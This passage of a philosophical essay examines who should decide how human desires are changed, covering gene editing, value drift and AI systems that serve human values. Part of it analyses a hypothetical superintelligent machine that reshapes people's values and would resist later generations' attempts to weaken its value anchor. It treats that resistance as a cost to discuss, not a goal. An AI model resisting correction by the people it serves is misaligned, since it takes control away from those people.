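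The philosopher Michael Sandel shared some of Habermas's unease, but he pointed out in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that children who get their genes by chance don't choose them either. Habermas could answer that genes received by chance aren't part of anyone's plan for the child. Still, it is hard to see why a talent should restrict a person more because somebody else intended it, especially since the person can ignore it.

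A desire is harder to ignore, because he would use it in deciding how to live. If adults could edit their own desires, he could remove the one his parents chose, so their design would be reversible. But he would have to want to remove it. If his parents had also given him a wish to stay musical, he would almost certainly never remove it, even though he could.

### A weathervane on a car

Lewis and Habermas imagined people who meant to design other people, but with value learning this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI engineer who has written two essays about this calls it the *mutable values problem*. Suppose a machine far more capable than any human has one permanent goal, to arrange the world according to human values, whatever those are. It learns that values depend partly on upbringing, conversation and the media, all of which it affects. It can therefore partly choose which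 values it will end up pursuing.

People often expect an intelligent agent to protect its goals. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he doesn't want anyone killed. This machine's goal is to give people what they want, and that goal stays the same when their wants change, just as someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashions can keep that goal while replacing her whole wardrobe every year. If people want one thing and get it, then come to want another and get that, the machine has succeeded throughout.

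In the second essay, more than two years after the first, the engineer compared this to mounting a weathervane on a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. Such a system might settle down, race off in one direction, swing back and forth or wander. *Value drift* is change in values that accumulates without a good reason. He gave a chance of about 50%, which he called an informed guess, that drift would eventually leave nothing we would recognise as human values.

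One reader replied that a well-designed machine wouldn't just go along with whatever people wanted at the time. The engineer agreed that it would study people in depth, but said it would have to keep its research up to date, as a company must to avoid selling the products of fifty years ago. More careful research would then only make the machine follow changes in what people want more closely. The reader still has a point, because a machine that understood people well would know that they don't want to be led somewhere they would hate. This protects them for as long as they still care about avoiding that outcome.

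### Engineering away psychopathy and war

Some psychologists think psychopathy is largely genetic. The engineer's first example supposes that they are right, that 2% to 4% of people are psychopaths, and that doctors can prevent the condition by editing a newborn's genes. Nearly everyone else fears psychopaths and would like there to be none. The psychopaths would rather stay as they are, but they wouldn't want everyone to be like them, because they do best among people who trust each other. There is little room for compromise, so the engineer expects the majority to get its way within a few generations. He thinks he agrees with the majority, though it makes him squeamish.

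A machine that served human values would then have no psychopaths left to consider. If 97% of people had favoured the change and 3% had opposed it, support would eventually rise to 100% because the opponents' successors would have different minds. Edit D did the same thing to Ana on a smaller scale by removing the desire that was losing. That unanimity would not be evidence that the change was right. The better argument for the change is how many people it would spare from being cheated, beaten or killed.

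His second example is war. People find it easier to kill their enemies when they see them as less than human. Doctors might be able to remove this tendency, but if only one country did so, it could lose to a country that hadn't. He therefore suggests changing the tendency so that people can dehumanise only a group that has already dehumanised somebody else, which would prevent anyone from starting if everyone had the change.

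Few people would defend the tendency, but the edit works only if nearly everyone receives it, including people who would refuse. It might also fail because a government that wanted a war would only have to persuade its citizens that the other side had started it.

### What to hold on to

A machine that follows people's values may also change them, and so change its own goal. One way to avoid this is to have it follow the values people would have had without its influence. We could at least ignore values that somebody produced through terror, lies or addiction, since these methods do obvious damage. This doesn't settle how to treat values that come from ordinary upbringing, because there is no neutral way to bring up a child.

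The engineer considers several starting points:

- **Hunter-gatherers' values.** People evolved for that life, but hunter-gatherer cultures differ widely, and someone raised in one would have no developed views about gene editing.
- **The values of a world without AI.** If that world had banned AI, its people would be unusually cautious. If it had AI that tried not to affect anyone, we would have to say what that means, when even chess programs have changed how people feel about chess.
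- **Values just before the machine arrived.** These are well documented, but people then had hardly thought about the choices the machine would make possible.
- **The average of everyone who has ever lived.** Only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now, so the average would include a great many prejudices that most of us are glad to have lost.

Making change slower isn't enough, as a simple model of drift shows. Suppose a society's values move a distance *s* at each step, in a random direction. After *n* steps their typical distance from the start is

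*s*√*n*

So 100 steps of size *s* take them about 10*s* away. If we halve the size of each step, they need four times as many steps to go as far, but they still get there. They may also never come back. A random walk on a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about a third. The chance falls further as the number of dimensions rises, and human values can vary in far more than three ways.

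What would keep them nearby is a pull towards the start. If each step also closes a fraction *k* of the remaining distance, the typical distance settles at

*s* / √(1 − (1 − *k*)²)

With *k* = 0.1 this is about 2.3*s*, however long the process runs. With *k* = 0 there is no limit, and with *k* = 1 each change disappears at the next step, which is close to value lock-in. People change their values for reasons, not at random, so the model probably exaggerates the danger. But in the model the choice between lock-in and drift is a matter of degree, and somebody has to choose the value of *k*.

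The engineer doesn't know how to pick it. He also thinks the pull would last only if it were part of the machine's permanent goal. The machine would then resist any later generation that tried to weaken the pull, and he admits this would give the dead a veto over the living.

Under his tentative compromise, the machine would serve the values people have at the time, using their evolved instincts to break ties. Engineered values would count only if the people who held them could survive with Stone Age technology, in some natural environment, as well as a species that had evolved there. The war edit would pass this test because tribes with the conditional tendency should beat tribes with the old one. The psychopathy edit would fail because psychopaths could evolve again and exploit everyone else. The machine would therefore have to keep counting the wishes of the missing psychopaths, 2% to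 4% of people, unless everyone else was also engineered to spot and resist psychopaths. Value changes caused by brain implants would almost never count.

This test is definite, and it doesn't freeze anything. But the ability to survive on the savannah has little to do with which wants deserve satisfying. An edit that made people crueller but better at surviving would pass, while one that made them kinder but slightly worse at hunting would fail. If Ana got edit E2 from an implant, the machine would keep serving her old, weaker desire to compose, even though she had asked for a stronger one.

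### Letting only the means change

Another reader of the second essay thought the engineer had confused two kinds of change. A *terminal* value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* value is something she wants as a means to something else. Suppose a man wants all human beings to flourish but believes members of some race aren't fully human. Then he meets some of them, sees he was wrong and starts to care how they fare. His beliefs have improved, but his terminal value hasn't changed.

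On this view, people should welcome new instrumental values but not new terminal ones, because facts alone can't show that a terminal value is mistaken. A powerful machine should therefore lock in everyone's terminal values immediately. The reader expected a well-designed machine to work this out for itself.

The engineer replied that people's values don't divide neatly into means and ends. People want to quench their thirst for its own sake, though thirst evolved as a means of staying alive. Many people pay for drugs that make them less hungry. Many Christians want to become better Christians for its own sake, so one of their terminal values is to change their terminal values.

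The reader answered some of this by saying that people who take the drugs want to be healthier or slimmer, so they are changing a means to that end. He also suggested telling the two kinds of value apart by asking why you want something and seeing whether you can give a further reason.

The distinction is clear in theory, but the test would be hard to use on Ana. Asked why she wants to compose, she might sincerely say on different days that music is beautiful, that she would like to have made something, or that she has always wanted to. A machine that had to make her terminal values permanent would need a complete list of them, and it couldn't correct an error later. The Christian's case is the stronger reply, and it applies to Ana too. She wishes composing moved her more. If that wish is one of her terminal values, a machine that locked them all in would have to lock in her wish for one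 of them to change.

The same reader suggested a less drastic option for a machine that predicted drift. It could cure many diseases, make the world much better by present standards, stop people from building another such machine and then switch itself off. People would keep control of their own values, though they would have permanently lost one important choice. They would also keep whatever editing technology they already had, so their values could still drift without the machine.

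### A chain of approved steps

If we hold nothing fixed, we might rely on each version of a person or society to approve the next. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 essay on idealised values defended a method of this kind, in which we take small steps, starting with the most obvious problems, rather than trust any version of ourselves that approves of itself. People who are fighting each other or trying to survive a catastrophe are badly placed to decide what is good, but they will be better judges of what to do next if they first remove the danger.

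Another reader compared this to working on a philosophy problem while cold and exhausted. The sensible thing is to get warm and sleep, and then perhaps organise a conference. At each stage you leave the problem to someone who shares your concerns but can think about it better.

The commenter who proposed the method thought its simplest form would soon stop being useful. Once we fix the obvious problems, we have to decide which further changes are improvements, and people disagree about that. He added that even the early steps depend on values. For example, peace can change which groups have power, just as rest can change which desires a person acts on.

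The case against the method is that Ana may approve of next year's Ana, who approves of the one after, without the first Ana approving of the third. The engineer's example is a society that decides, for no very good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. People edit their genes to keep up with the neighbours, and their children inherit the taste. In the past, shared instincts have tended to pull people back from fads. Edited people could remove those instincts one by one, each for a reason that seemed good at the time.

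We could ask more people in the chain. Suppose each step can move a person's values by 1, and everyone objects to a successor whose values are more than 3 away from their own. If we ask only the latest person, she never objects. If we also ask the person from four steps back, she objects to the fourth move in a row. But the others can skip a turn, and the person from four steps back is then someone with values closer to theirs, who allows the next move. In the long run, this extra check only slows the change from four moves in every four steps to three. To limit the total distance, we would have to keep asking the first person forever, which gives her the permanent veto again.

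A subtler problem is that people's judgement changes along with their values. We have some skill at judging whom to trust, but we developed it among people whose wants had not been altered. One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he would defer to a wiser version of himself only while that version stayed within the normal human range. If he is right, a person's approval of each successive change is weaker evidence that the change is good than their approval of the last.

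A chain of changes can end somewhere the first person would refuse to go without having gone wrong. She may be prejudiced, or the result may be unfamiliar. The engineer has a more specific fear, that we would come to understand the later society on its own terms and still reject it, along with nearly every step that led there. Asking whether we would still reject it once we understood it is a better test than a first impression, but nobody can apply that test to a future that doesn't exist yet. Approval at each step is only weak evidence that the result is good, though it is good evidence that nobody forced the changes.

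### The reversal test

People may favour their present values just because they are used to them. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this in "The Reversal Test" (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to reduce it, she should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Their main example was intelligence, which many people don't want to raise and hardly anyone wants to lower.

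The test works well on the share of psychopaths in the population. Someone who objects to reducing it from 3% probably doesn't want to raise it to 6% either. They can't justify their position by saying that evolution keeps the share at about 3%, because that explains the number without showing that it is a good one. But they might say that no government should have the power to redesign infants' characters, which is a proper explanation because it applies equally to raising and lowering the share.

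In a footnote to *Deep Utopia*, aliens arrive on Earth and insist on preserving its natural splendour, including its psychopathic killers and death squads, rather than let healthy, peaceful people replace them. Bostrom finds this appallingly callous. One reader of a review of the book asked whether we would rather have the aliens remould us into the form they preferred. Another thought that a world of uniformly contented people would be less inventive and easier to take over. Bostrom may well be right that the world would be better without death squads, but that doesn't settle the first reader's question of who may change it.

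The test is less useful for judging changes to a person's values. We can judge a change in intelligence by values that stay the same. But someone who cares about her friends exactly as much as she thinks she should will object to caring more or less. She can explain why the present amount is right, because she judges it by her present values. Edited Ana could say the same about her game. Anyone satisfied with her own values passes the test, whatever those values are.

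The present Ana is dissatisfied, which counts in her favour. She rejects edit F but would welcome a change in the opposite direction, so she isn't just defending the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal. A chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and the treatment will make them cleverer than they have ever been. If they wouldn't poison the water again to prevent this, they should ask why they originally objected to becoming cleverer.

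We can adapt this for someone who likes the idea of edit E2 but hesitates to ask for it. Suppose a medicine she needs would dull her love of music, and an implant would cancel that effect. When she stops the medicine, the implant will leave her with a stronger desire to compose than she had at the start. If she wouldn't want that desire reduced to its old level, her hesitation may have been just attachment to what she was used to. She should decide before she stops the medicine, because afterwards the stronger desire will affect her answer.

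### Five candidates

The decision about how to change people's wants could belong to the person or generation that exists now, the one that will live with the result, the public, or separate communities. Or we could leave the result open and restrict only the methods anyone may use to reach it.

| What has authority | Ana | A generation not yet born |
|---|---|---|
| The present self | She refuses edit F and may ask for E2 | The living choose, and others live with the result |
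| The later self | She approves of edit F once she has had it | It may be grateful for almost any design |
| A public vote | Her neighbours vote on her evenings | It has no vote, and the winners can design the next voters |
| Communities with a right to leave | She can move to one that suits her | Its members may never want to leave |
| Limits on the means | Edits in her sleep are out, and slow, reversible ones are allowed | It can't consent, so the limits must protect its ability to change |

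Ana's present self has a good claim to decide, because her life would change and only she can refuse beforehand. But if she has authority just because she is the present self, edited Ana will have the same authority tomorrow. To protect Ana as she is now, we also need a rule against changing her without her consent. The living have a weaker claim to decide for people who aren't born yet, since those lives aren't their own.

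Waiting for the later self's opinion is a problem because the technician can produce that opinion. A similar problem arises between generations. A reader of Ammann's essay on changing values suggested polling people at different ages to find out whether their values change. A poll could show that they do, but the people surveyed afterwards would judge the change by their new values, and nobody can poll the unborn. Likewise, the heater in Bostrom's story could ask to become a heater again only after the trustees had given it a mind.

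Voting is a better way to decide what technicians may do to anyone than what Ana should want. If her neighbours voted on how she should spend her evenings, experiments on the "true self" suggest they would mostly choose the version of her they admired. Voting about future people also lets voters influence later votes. If 60% of a town voted to give every newborn the majority's tastes, the next generation would vote almost unanimously. Yudkowsky's machine, which consults everyone alive when it starts, would have the same problem if those people decided who came next.

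Robert Nozick offered a way to avoid choosing one version for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he doubted that any single way of life could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. His utopia is a framework in which people form many communities, which may have strict rules as long as members are free to leave for another. Ana could join a colony of composers, and people who wanted edit F could live somewhere that offered it.

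The freedom to leave protects people only if they can want to leave. Nozick noticed this in the thought experiment he used to introduce the framework. In that experiment, anyone may imagine a world into existence, and the world's inhabitants may leave for worlds of their own, but nobody may stipulate that the inhabitants most want to live there. Without that restriction, a designer could keep them forever without using force. A real community with the technology to edit wants could make its members want to stay in just the way the restriction forbids.

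Children are the hardest case, as Nozick recognised. He thought they must somehow learn what alternatives exist elsewhere. That would help a child who is merely ignorant, but not one whose parents had edited her to find every alternative repellent.

The engineer would also worry much less about drift if humanity were spreading to other stars and its branches were changing in different directions, because some branches would probably keep whatever the others lost. But he expects people to edit themselves long before they settle other stars. Variety also doesn't last by itself, because where groups differ and compete, the ones that grow fastest tend to take over, whether or not anyone admires their values.

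The remaining option is to limit how a person's wants may be changed, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes for AI systems. For Ana, such limits seem better than the other options. They can forbid edits without her consent, persuasion that works only if she doesn't notice it, and changes she can't interrupt or undo, while leaving the rest to her. They also provide what was missing from the present self's claim and the right to leave.

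Safeguards based on consent and judgement do less for the unborn, who can't consent and have no judgement to bypass. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. A rule based on this would forbid parents to give a child any desire that she couldn't later examine and give up, such as a love of music that came with a wish never to lose it. But it wouldn't tell parents whether to give her a love of music, a love of games or neither, and once they are able to choose, leaving it to chance is also a choice.

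### Time to think first

Even if nobody interferes with Ana, she has to decide what to want. Bostrom sees the challenge of a world in which human nature is fully malleable as philosophical and spiritual, not technological. He suggests that someone with nothing left to strive for could set herself an arbitrary goal, as golfers do, and use the technology to make herself care about reaching it. This gives Ana a reason to have some absorbing desire, but either a desire to compose or a desire to play games would qualify. One reviewer of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* complained that it pays too much attention to the values of the people who now argue about utopia and AI, since cultures have changed so much before and probably will again.

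In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recommends that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should begin a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future would be best while avoiding decisions it can't reverse. This might take centuries. If people could edit their values, they would presumably allow reversible edits during this period and postpone any that would spread through the whole species.

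In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are less hopeful, and doubt that thinking would lead most people both to agree about what is best and to be moved to pursue it. They see more promise in bargaining between people who still disagree, provided that no small group has taken power and nobody gets their way by making threats. Bargaining suits Nozick's communities, which could trade resources and leave each other alone. But people who don't exist yet can't bargain, and a group could strengthen its position by creating more people who shared its aims.

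A long reflection also requires that nobody adjust people's minds while they reflect. Somebody would have to enforce that and decide when the reflection was finished. Still, agreeing to wait would be easier than agreeing on what everyone should want, and people could stop waiting if it turned out to be a mistake.

Waiting can also change what Ana wants. While she thinks it over, she will go on playing her game most evenings. If the game is habit-forming in the way that phones seem to be, she will want it a little more by the time she decides.
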